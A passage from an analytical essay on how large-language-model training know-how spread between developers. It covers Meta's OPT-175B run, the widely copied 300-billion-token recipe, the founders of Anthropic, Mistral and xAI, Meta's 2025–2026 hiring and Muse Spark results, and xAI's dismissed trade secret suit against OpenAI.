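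Chips failed often. Over two months, Zhang and colleagues restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimated more than 70 automatic restarts. They replaced over 100 machines, and learned to keep some chips in reserve so that a failure would not stop the run for long. *OPT-175B*, a web page of notes on the model, gives the run's length as 63 calendar days, while Zhang gives 56. By either figure, useful training took up little more than half the time.

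The other problem was that the loss, which should fall, would suddenly jump. Much of this seems to have been connected with how the computer stored numbers. To save memory, Meta's engineers used a 16-bit format called FP16, which rounds very small numbers to zero. Training software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before calculating the adjustments to the parameters, then dividing the adjustments by the same factor. When the numbers get too large, it reduces the factor. When the loss jumped, the factor fell to zero and the values in the model's last layer grew sharply.

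When training failed, the engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate. They learned from experience to choose copies where the loss-scaling factor was at least 1 and the last layer's activations were starting to fall. They also lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimizer, but it did not work and they switched back.

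None of this was in the GPT-3 paper, and some of it was already known elsewhere. Zhang called it an oversight not to have used bfloat16, another 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of values. A member of her audience pointed out that FP16 was known to cause instability. Someone who had trained a model of this size with bfloat16 could probably have saved the team some of this trouble in one conversation. At the same workshop, Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led the training of Google's PaLM, described another fix for similar spikes. Her team went back to a point before the spike and skipped the batches of text that seemed to have caused it.

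Small experiments were a poor substitute for such advice. Zhang said that many of the problems were hard to reproduce in smaller models, and the abstract of her talk for @Scale, an engineering conference series, lists the limits of small-scale results as a topic. A model with 66 billion parameters was less stable than the full-sized one.

According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the company released its notes so that other researchers could build on the work more easily. The 114-page logbook shows that a developer can write down a good deal of know-how if it chooses to. BLOOM's engineers had to step in less often than Meta's. *BLOOM* (2022) reports a single spike in the loss, from which the model soon recovered, and one or two chip failures a week. Cottier attributed part of BLOOM's success to the experience and public tools that had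 accumulated by then.

Two things weaken the inference from 78 days. Meta's engineers already had experience, as the company had released ordinary language models of up to 13 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion. They also had better tools in late 2021, including the extended Megatron-LM and chips up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. The same team starting in June 2020 would have needed longer and paid more, so part of the 17-month wait may have been worth it for that reason alone.

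There is also some doubt about whether Meta succeeded in copying GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on most of their tests, and Cottier calculated that it was about 2% less accurate on average, just inside his limit for a successful copy. Readers then told him that people who used both models found OPT-175B much worse, and he replied that he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. If they were right, Meta produced a model of GPT-3's size in 78 days but did not fully match its quality, and the published recipe was missing something. The missing part may have concerned the training text, since Zhang and colleagues suspected that PaLM did well even for its size because its text was better and more varied.

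The 78 days are therefore good evidence about Meta, which had money, chips and experienced staff, but weak evidence about anyone else. They also don't explain why Meta waited. If its managers doubted that the model was worth building, that doubt held Meta back, and the GPT-3 paper did not remove it straight away.

### Three hundred billion tokens

Teachers catch copied homework by its mistakes, because two pupils who give the same wrong answer have probably seen the same source. GPT-3's followers made the same mistake for about two years. Hoffmann and colleagues, who corrected it with the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, listed the sizes of the main models of the time and the number of tokens in their training. The last column here is the one divided by the other:

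| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | NVIDIA and Microsoft | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
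| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest of these models, has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the habit of enlarging models without adding training text to two published sources, the Kaplan scaling laws and the setup of GPT-3. GPT-3's setup seems to have had more influence. Megatron-Turing NLG took about 2.7 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, and applying the Kaplan rule to that amount gives about 365 billion parameters and about 390 billion tokens. NVIDIA and Microsoft built a much larger model than the rule recommended and trained it on less text.

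OPT-175B is the clearest case of copying. Meta's engineers had collected only about 180 billion tokens of text, but they set the learning rate to decline over 300 billion, the number GPT-3 was trained on, so the model had to go through much of the text more than once. If they had based the length of the run on the amount of text they had, they would have planned a shorter one.

In other cases, the supply of text determined how much developers trained on. The BLOOM team had a collection of about 341 billion tokens and trained its models on that amount. Good text in such quantities took work to gather, and several developers drew on the same public collections, so similar totals could arise without any copying. But the Kaplan rule implied that developers had little to gain from gathering more.

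Developers could also have made the mistake independently. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes it to judging models by the early part of their training, before they had finished learning. Short runs take little compute, and a team without the Kaplan paper might well have taken the same shortcut and been misled. Other developers may have kept to 300 billion tokens to make their models easier to compare with GPT-3. A large parameter count also attracted publicity, which gave companies a reason to build bigger models whatever the theory recommended.

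Google fits the pattern least. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives LaMDA 674 billion training tokens, four times the figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' list, and neither number is close to 300 billion. The same paper gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP as the training computation for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which implies about 770 billion tokens. Google evidently chose its own totals, though PaLM still had only 1.4 training tokens per parameter.

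Even with these exceptions, the likeliest explanation for most of the table is that developers read the same two papers. Someone who moved from OpenAI could also have passed on the figure of 300 billion tokens, but it had been in print since May 2020. The pattern also suggests that developers were not getting better advice privately. If OpenAI's staff had known by 2021 that 300 billion tokens was far too few, and word had reached other developers, some of them would have trained smaller models on more text. LaMDA may be an example, if the higher count of its training text is right, but it still had only about five tokens per parameter. The other followers in the table before Chinchilla all had fewer than two. Perhaps nothing leaked, or perhaps OpenAI had not noticed the mistake either.

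Copied numbers are evidence only of where a developer got its recipe. They don't show where it got the confidence to spend millions on a training run, or who taught its engineers to keep one going. Cottier estimated that a developer who followed the Chinchilla rule instead of copying the published recipe could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the computation.

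## Founders who left with the experience: Anthropic, Mistral and xAI

Most of the developers that followed GPT-3 knew it only from the outside, but several of the people who had trained it left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Mistral in Paris and xAI in the San Francisco Bay Area, both founded in 2023, also began with people who had worked on large models elsewhere. If know-how travels mainly with people, these three companies should have had an easier start than other followers.

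### Matching names across papers

Papers about large models tend to have long author lists. Readers can compare the list on an old paper with the list on a new company's first paper to see who changed employers, and the newer paper's date shows by when they had moved.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) described the first large models that Anthropic trained. It came out in December 2021, eleven months after the company's founding. Eight of its 22 authors also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper (Brown and colleagues), which has 31 authors. Five of those eight also co-wrote the scaling-law paper (Kaplan and colleagues), which has ten.

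All three papers state who did what, so it is possible to see whether people did similar work at both companies. For six of the eight, the answer matters to training:

| | At OpenAI | At Anthropic by December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Co-led the scaling-law research and used it to help plan GPT-3 | Led the project and worked on training the models |
| Sam McCandlish | Co-led the scaling-law research and used it to help plan GPT-3 | Led the training of the models |
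| Tom Brown | Helped build GPT-3's training software and run its training experiments | Led the work on training efficiently across many chips |
| Ben Mann | Helped build GPT-3's training software, run its training experiments and filter its text | Led data collection |
| Tom Henighan | Tested an older type of model for the scaling-law paper | Managed the computing cluster and studied numerical stability |
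| Dario Amodei | Led the GPT-3 research | Chief executive, advised the project |

Brown, Mann and Amodei were three of the four people credited with GPT-3's training experiments. The other two who left, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark, had worked on evaluation and policy, so they probably took little training know-how with them.

OpenAI also kept much of this experience. Of the four people who wrote the fast version of the model code for the scaling-law paper, only Brown left for Anthropic, and the three who prepared the training text all stayed.

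Author lists also miss people. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) names seven founders, two of whom, Daniela Amodei and Chris Olah, are on neither OpenAI paper. Nicholas Joseph, who had worked at OpenAI, is on neither paper either, although Askell and colleagues call him central to building Anthropic's training system. Early press counts were higher than eight. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted the Amodei siblings and at least nine others, while Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put the others at around twelve.

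### Anthropic's first large model

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in December 2020 and started the company about four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and that it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research".

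By December 2021 Anthropic had trained a family of seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each on 400 billion tokens. The largest took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about two fifths of what GPT-3 had needed and just enough to count as "GPT-3-like" under the definition Cottier used in his case studies. Starting from nothing, Anthropic therefore trained a model of roughly that class in at most eleven months. It must have taken less time, because Askell and colleagues ran many experiments on the finished models before they published.

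It is harder to tell whether the model was as good as GPT-3. One reader who commented on Cottier's study guessed, without offering measurements, that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by the middle of 2021. As a rough check, the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the constants they fitted, predicts losses for the two models within 1% of each other, with GPT-3 slightly ahead. The constants come from DeepMind's text and models, so they may not fit either company's exactly. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, published in 2023, called Claude "very similar" to OpenAI's models and found this unsurprising given where the founders had worked. This is also an outsider's inference, and similar products would have been likely anyway because most developers were by then building on the same published design.

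Anthropic's model came so close with less computation because it had fewer parameters and was trained on more text. The table compares the model with what the two published rules recommend for the same amount of computation. The Kaplan row is GPT-3 scaled down using the exponents in the scaling-law paper.

| 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, divided by | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
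| Kaplan rule, starting from GPT-3 | 86 billion | 230 billion | 2.7 |
| Anthropic's choice | 52 billion | 400 billion | 7.7 |
| Chinchilla rule | 32 billion | 630 billion | 20 |

Kaplan led the project, yet the model is far from his own rule and part of the way towards the correction that DeepMind published three months later. Others who followed the rule at the time were training on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The founders might already have suspected that the rule was wrong and brought that private knowledge with them from OpenAI.

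There are more ordinary explanations. Anthropic gave every model in the family the same 400 billion tokens, including the one with 13 million parameters, so it probably chose that number to suit the whole family. The company may also have lacked the chips for a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than their rule recommends "because of hardware constraints".

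Most of the rest of the recipe was public. Askell and colleagues took their models' fixed ratio of width to depth from the scaling-law paper and trained the models much as OpenAI had trained GPT-3. Just over half of the training text came from filtered web pages and about a third from books. Most of the smaller collections came from the Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset. The visible differences from GPT-3 were modest. Python code made up 10% of the training text, and the models could take in 8,192 tokens at once, four times as many as GPT-3.

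The know-how is harder to see. Henighan's experiments on numerical stability are the best clue, because Meta lost so much time to instability on OPT-175B. Anthropic had someone working on the problem in its first year, although it is unclear from the paper whether he had encountered it at OpenAI.

### What Amodei says the founders took with them

Amodei has explained in several interviews why he left OpenAI. In July 2023 he told a conference audience that, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group there had come to believe two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that "if you pour more compute into these models, they'll get better and better", with almost no end to it. The second was that scaling was not enough, because computation alone does not give a model its values. The group shared these beliefs and trusted one another, so they left to start a company. The transcript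 is in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

On this account the founders took their belief in scaling with them, but Amodei has said that they disagreed with OpenAI over safety, not scaling. In a February 2026 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that many people dismissed scaling in 2019, but that he and his colleagues argued for it to OpenAI's leaders, who started to believe them. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI had gone down the same path, Amodei replied, "we succeeded". He said he doubted that OpenAI was serious about developing the technology in the right way.

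Anthropic's founders brought their belief in scaling from OpenAI, which continued to hold it. Readers of the two papers could have acquired the same belief, but many were slow to act on it. Meta had the papers from mid-2020 and began its copy of GPT-3 in October 2021. By then Anthropic, with far less money, had been at work for nine months. This comparison of two companies can't prove much, since Google and Naver moved earlier than either, but it suggests that people who have watched a result emerge need less persuading to bet on it than people who have read about it.

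Amodei gave these interviews two and five years after the events, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in appearing to have been right early. He also does not discuss the practical side of training in them. He would have little reason to discuss a former employer's unpublished methods, so his silence is not evidence that the founders brought none with them.

Anthropic's funding announcement described the team by its earlier research, including GPT-3, scaling laws and learning from human preferences. This work was already published and served as the team's credentials, but investors could get access to the researchers themselves only by backing the company.

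### Mistral and xAI

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in the spring of 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind and is the third author of the Chinchilla paper. Lample and Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters that Meta described in February 2023. Meta trained the smaller models on far more than twenty tokens per parameter.

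Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. Its paper has 18 authors, including four of LLaMA's 14 and two of Chinchilla's 22, Mensch and Diego de Las Casas. A third of the 18 had therefore worked on one of the two projects that did most to establish how to train a small model well.

In Mistral's own tests, its model with 7 billion parameters beat Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion. Other companies without any of these authors had already released models with 7 billion parameters that year, so Mistral's stood out for its quality at that size. The paper describes changes to the attention operation that make the model cheaper to run, but not what text the model was trained on or how much. The founders' know-how therefore probably lies in what Mistral didn't publish. An outsider can't tell how much of it came from Meta or DeepMind and how much the team worked out that summer.

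Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023 and presented it publicly in July with eleven other founders, who came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Two of them, Igor Babuschkin and Toby Pohlen, had worked at DeepMind and co-written the paper on Gopher. Babuschkin had also worked at OpenAI, and he and Greg Yang, a founder from Microsoft, had co-written a 2022 paper on how to find good training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. The company said that members of the team had worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

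In November 2023 xAI announced its first model, Grok-1, and called the product the best it could do with two months of training. It reported that Grok-1 scored 73% on the exam benchmark that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4. When xAI released the weights the following March, outsiders learned that Grok-1 was a mixture of experts with 314 billion parameters.

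The author-list method works less well for xAI, which published no paper on Grok-1 with a list of contributors. The evidence is instead a list of founders and the company's description of their earlier work. A company that is recruiting and raising money will describe its staff's experience as favorably as it can.

| | Anthropic | Mistral | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work by the team | Scaling-law paper (5 of 10 authors), GPT-3 (8 of 31) | LLaMA (4 of 14 authors), Chinchilla (2 of 22) | Gopher (two founders), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by the company's account |
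| Founded | January 2021 | April 2023 | March 2023 |
| First model made public | December 2021, in a paper | September 2023, as a download | November 2023, as a chatbot |
| Months from founding | at most 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Size of that model | 52 billion parameters | 7 billion | 314 billion, mixture of experts |
| Money raised by then or soon after | $124 million | €105 million | about $135 million by December 2023, besides Musk's own means |
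| Training computation | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | not published | not published |

The rows are less comparable than they look. Anthropic waited until March 2023 to release Claude widely, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), so it took 26 months to reach a public product. Mistral's model was small and came out in a year when chips and software were much better than in 2021.

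### Was it the people?

One could argue that the founders' experience was decisive. They had carried out some of the largest training runs in the world, and within a year their new companies had models close to those of their former employers. Teams that had only the papers took longer.

The claim that founders took experience with them is well supported for Anthropic, since the contribution statements name the people who ran GPT-3's training experiments. It is weaker for Mistral and xAI. Being one of 22 authors on the Chinchilla paper does not show that someone kept a training run going, and the Gopher paper, which Babuschkin and Pohlen co-authored, has about 80. Experience also becomes outdated quickly. The software that OpenAI used for GPT-3 stayed at OpenAI, so Anthropic's staff had to write their own, with help from people who had never worked on GPT-3.

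How quickly the three companies caught up depends on which models they are compared with. Anthropic's December 2021 model came close to one that OpenAI had probably finished training about two years earlier, and OpenAI had made further progress since then. xAI's first model beat GPT-3.5 according to xAI's own figures but was well behind GPT-4. Mistral has the best claim to have overtaken a former employer of its founders within months, though only among small models, where a newcomer with little money can compete.

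The comparison with teams that had only the papers is the weakest part of the case, because the answer changes with the starting date:

| | From the GPT-3 paper | From the start of the work |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months to the end of training | over a year |
| Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model | 18 months to publication | at most 11 months |
| Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months to release | 78 days to the end of training |

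Anthropic was behind DeepMind and ahead of Meta in time elapsed since the GPT-3 paper. But from the start of the work, Meta's engineers trained a much larger model in a quarter of the time Anthropic took, without anyone credited on the GPT-3 paper. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic, which first had to find the staff, cluster and code that Meta already had from earlier models. A fairer comparison would be with a new company that had the same money but nobody from OpenAI, but no such company existed. EleutherAI is the nearest case, as it also began from nothing, in 2020, and had published its 20-billion-parameter model by early 2022. It used less than half as much computation as Anthropic, but it depended on donated chips, so its smaller model may reflect a lack of money more than a lack of experience.

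Experience can also help founders raise money. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first five months, two and a half times what Cottier estimated the whole GPT-3 project had cost. A company with that much money could have afforded many mistakes, but investors probably would not have given it to a new company whose founders had only read the GPT-3 paper. The founders' record probably mattered at least as much for raising the money as for spending it well. Musk didn't need that help with fundraising, but he still recruited people who had trained large models before xAI trained its first.

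Anthropic's founders had written some of the papers themselves, which complicates the matter further. Much like developer B in the invented case, Anthropic had two sources for the same rule. OpenAI could not have slowed Anthropic much by keeping both papers secret, because Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown would still have known what was in them. If they had stayed at OpenAI, another new company could have copied most of the same recipe from the published papers. Publication may even have helped those who left, because they were free to use and cite in public what would otherwise have been OpenAI's secrets.

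Nobody can know how the three companies would have done without their founders' experience. They are also a biased sample, because people remember the companies that succeeded. Experienced founders and ample money do not guarantee speed or survival. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, had among its founders Karén Simonyan, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, and it raised far more money than Mistral, yet it took more than a year to announce its first model. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff.

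Meta's experience allows a rough estimate for Anthropic. Meta's team lost at most 45 days to everything other than the computation itself, including its mistakes. A new company without researchers who had worked on GPT-3 would also have needed time, perhaps a few months, to find and hire engineers who could learn as fast. On these figures, the founders' know-how brought Anthropic's first large model forward by roughly three to six months, and only the upper end meets the half-year standard for a substantial gain. This estimate leaves out the effect of the founders' record on investors and recruits, which could have been larger.

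The estimate applies to 2021, when the recipe for the best publicly known model had been published. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Companies that wanted to match it could learn much less from papers, so they had more reason to hire engineers who had worked on it.

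## Hiring between AI developers since 2025: Meta's results and the xAI lawsuit

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recruited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to AFP's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026), he often approached them personally and paid heavily. One of his recruits, Ruoming Pang of Apple, got a package reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years if he met milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026). That is about four times Cottier's estimate of the whole GPT-3 project's cost.

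Companies that pay such sums presumably expect something they cannot get from papers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists three such things: judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other sought-after scientists. Only some of this is know-how, so a successful hire does not show that the recruit brought a rival's methods.

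### Who moved

Meta's recruits included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI, Anton Bakhtin, who had worked on Claude at Anthropic, and Daniel Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Several other recruits soon left. Ruoming Pang, who ran AI infrastructure at Meta's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, went to OpenAI in February 2026 after seven months at Meta. According to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026), another recruit left for OpenAI after a few weeks and never listed Meta on his LinkedIn profile.

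Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost people to both Meta and OpenAI. By April 2026 Meta had reportedly hired at least seven of its founding team (Tech Times, *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab*, 2026). Others went back to OpenAI. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Another of the four, Luke Metz, had already returned to OpenAI when Meta hired him in August (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026).

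In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind most large language models) and of early work on mixtures of experts, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic. Shazeer's move is more relevant to scaling, because Jumper is best known for work on a different kind of model.

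| Researcher | Employers in order | Latest move |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | Google, Apple, Meta, OpenAI | February 2026 |
| Noam Shazeer | Google, Character.ai, Google, OpenAI | June 2026 |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | June 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI (reported) | July 2026 |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Meta | August 2026 |

xAI lost its founders altogether. By June 2026 all eleven people who had started the company with Elon Musk had gone, and Musk said it "was not built right first time around", according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). Whatever experience they brought in 2023, the company has since had to replace it or keep it in its code and its remaining staff.

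These reports name famous people but don't show how many staff move between developers overall. Measuring that would require knowing how many technical staff each developer employs, how many join and leave each year, and where they come from and go. The one large total in the reports, more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI, probably includes many who design devices. Public profiles would miss people like the recruit who never listed Meta. Comparing author lists, as with Anthropic, works less well now that companies publish less.

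Repeated moves also make knowledge harder to trace. If something Metz knows helps Meta, an outsider cannot tell whether he learned it at OpenAI, at Thinking Machines or on his return to OpenAI. The semiconductor studies found that knowledge flows back to the firm an engineer has left, so OpenAI may have gained knowledge from Thinking Machines too.

### Meta before and after

Meta's case is close to a before-and-after test of hiring. The company released Llama 4 in April 2025, recruited a new team that summer, and released that team's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026.

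Llama 4 had fallen behind rival models, and critics accused Meta of manipulating its test results. A former Meta executive denied that the company had trained on the test questions, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg then put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new organisation.

Meta claimed in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it could now reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute", or less than a tenth of the computation. It credited nine months of work on model architecture, optimisation (the method of adjusting the parameters) and the choice of training data.

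To get this figure, Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a scaling law to the results, and compared how many FLOP the old and new recipes needed to reach the same performance. To use invented numbers, if the old recipe needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some score, Meta's claim implies that the new one would need less than 10^24. That saving is roughly equivalent to a tenfold larger compute budget.

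The figure compares two recipes, so it does not show how much computation Meta used for Muse Spark. It also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict its training data, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Estimates from small models can miss problems that appear only at full size, as Meta's own engineers found with OPT-175B. Maverick was also a weak model to compare against, so a recipe ten times as efficient as Maverick's could still be no better than a rival's. Meta said that Muse Spark was also much more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison", but the companies with the strongest models rarely release their base models, which are the models as they stand after pretraining.

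Meta's Muse Spark came fourth on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an outside company that tests models from many developers, according to *Life After Llama*. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis judged Meta to have closed the gap with the leaders in a single release, but found the model weaker at tasks that take an AI system many steps. On a benchmark of such tasks, Muse Spark scored 1,427, compared with 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 1,648 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

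Later versions continued the recovery, though more of the evidence comes from Meta itself. In July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* promised major gains in coding and using software tools, but Fortune found the model still behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented a larger series as "the next step on our scaling ladder" and claimed the best results of any model on some multi-step tasks. In November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reported that a new small model matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, based on Artificial Analysis's results and Meta's own cost estimate.

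### What else changed at Meta

Meta's results improved after the hiring, but companies often do better after a bad release anyway, and several other things changed in the same year.

MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) described Meta's three-year plan to spend over $600 billion in the United States on AI. Extra chips make a training recipe more efficient only indirectly, by letting engineers try many more variations on small models, which is how developers usually find a better one.

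Meta's AI management also changed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of 2025 after more than a decade and publicly criticised Wang's lack of experience in AI research. Inside Wang's organisation, a small and secretive group called TBD Lab built the new models. According to Fortune (2026), Meta also set up a unit to build a "data engine" for improving them. If the previous managers had held the team back, it could have improved under new ones without learning anything from a rival.

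Meta also had new sources of data. It had invested heavily in Wang's company, which prepares training data for AI developers. For health questions alone, more than 1,000 physicians helped Meta choose the training data. Meta credited better data as one of the three improvements behind its gain in efficiency.

Finally, Meta's engineers could read another year of other developers' papers. In January 2025, DeepSeek had published an account of training a model to reason by reinforcement learning, too late to help Llama 4 much. *Life After Llama* also says that the way Muse Spark runs several copies of itself on a problem resembles the approach of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

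Money alone is unlikely to explain Meta's recovery, because Meta already had plenty of money and chips when it built Llama 4. Published papers can't explain all of it either, because Muse Spark gained on rivals who could read the same papers. The remaining explanations are the new people, the new managers and the new data, which are hard to separate. Wang, for example, was a recruit, a manager and a former supplier of data.

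The dates fit the view that the recruits mattered. Nine months before April 2026 is July 2025, when the new organisation started work. Pang was there for seven of those months and reportedly told colleagues before leaving that Meta's infrastructure was in good shape, so Meta had probably built much of what he knew into its systems by then. But Meta's announcement doesn't name anyone who built the model, so outsiders can't match recruits to improvements. Contribution statements made that possible for Anthropic.

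By the half-year standard, the hires were decisive only if Meta would have needed until October 2026 or later to build an equally good model without them. That is possible. Meta had experienced staff, money and access to published research before Llama 4 and still fell behind, so it probably needed new people. It is much less clear that they had to come from rivals. Capable engineers who were free to make their own decisions might have rebuilt the same systems from published methods, and nothing Meta has released shows which of its improvements, if any, began at OpenAI or Google.

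### xAI takes OpenAI to court

A lawsuit can sometimes settle such questions, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify, but xAI's suit against OpenAI did not reach that stage.

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, and nearly all went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI accused one of them of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account and another of copying files that included a recording of a meeting with Musk.

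xAI began by suing an individual, Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on training its Grok 4 model. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) dates that suit to August 2025. A judge temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of any confidential material he held, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Li has denied wrongdoing, and he never worked there.

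On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), replied that the complaint did not show that OpenAI had received or used any secrets. They argued that the complaint relied on "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone who takes a similar job at a rival is bound to use what they know. California courts reject this theory, though some other American courts accept it.

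On 24 February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case but let xAI try again. She found that the complaint described what xAI's former staff had done and almost nothing that OpenAI had done. Two of the eight former employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they took files, but she did not think this was enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged them. The evidence about the others was weaker. Two had kept work chats on their own devices, one had tried and failed to open an xAI document after starting at OpenAI, and xAI did not claim that two others had taken anything.

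xAI asked for six months to look for evidence. Lin refused in March, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported, because a company should investigate before it sues. xAI then filed a narrower complaint about a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too, this time with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot bring the same claim again, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1.04 million of its legal fees.

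### Why the interview was not enough

xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that forbids a company to acquire, disclose or use a trade secret improperly. It relied on two theories, and Lin explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* why each had failed.

One theory was that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, knew that Li had worked on it for Grok 4, and asked him to present a past project to specialists in the field. Lin did not accept that asking about the work amounted to asking for its secrets. Employers routinely ask candidates about earlier projects, and nothing in the complaint suggested that Li had to reveal anything confidential to answer. If the question alone were enough, she wrote, employers could be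 liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

xAI's other theory was that Li had disclosed its secrets to OpenAI in the presentation. For OpenAI to be liable on that ground, it had to know, or have reason to know, that the information was a trade secret and that Li was breaking a duty of confidentiality or had revealed it by mistake. xAI pointed out that the first slide carried the words "confidential material". But the complaint did not say that Li had shown the slides. Even if he had, Lin reasoned, the interviewers could have taken the label to refer to his confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, or to information that was sensitive without being a trade secret. xAI had not ruled out these innocent explanations, and it had not given the court a copy of the slides.

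Lin added that OpenAI would not have been liable even if its engineers had recognised a secret. She read the law as requiring an active step to obtain the secret, and xAI alleged only that OpenAI's staff had listened.

xAI's description of the slides matters here whatever its legal value. It said that they covered its training recipes, the sources of problems it had met in training, and which methods had worked best. That is recipe and know-how together. If the description is right, an hour's talk could have given a rival's engineers several useful results. Even so, the lost offer meant that Li could not stay to help apply them.

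Lin's ruling does not establish whether this happened. At this stage a judge decides whether a complaint, if true, would make the defendant liable, and nobody had yet tested xAI's account. OpenAI has said that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

### Knowledge that leaves no record

Trade secret lawsuits tend to focus on files, because downloading, uploading or copying them to a laptop leaves traces, while an engineer's memory of which settings failed does not. California law also lets engineers use much of what they know in a new job. In a 2020 case described in Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a state appeal court held that a company cannot sue a former employee for trade secret theft merely for using their own knowledge at a new employer. Such a suit would amount to a non-compete agreement imposed after the fact.

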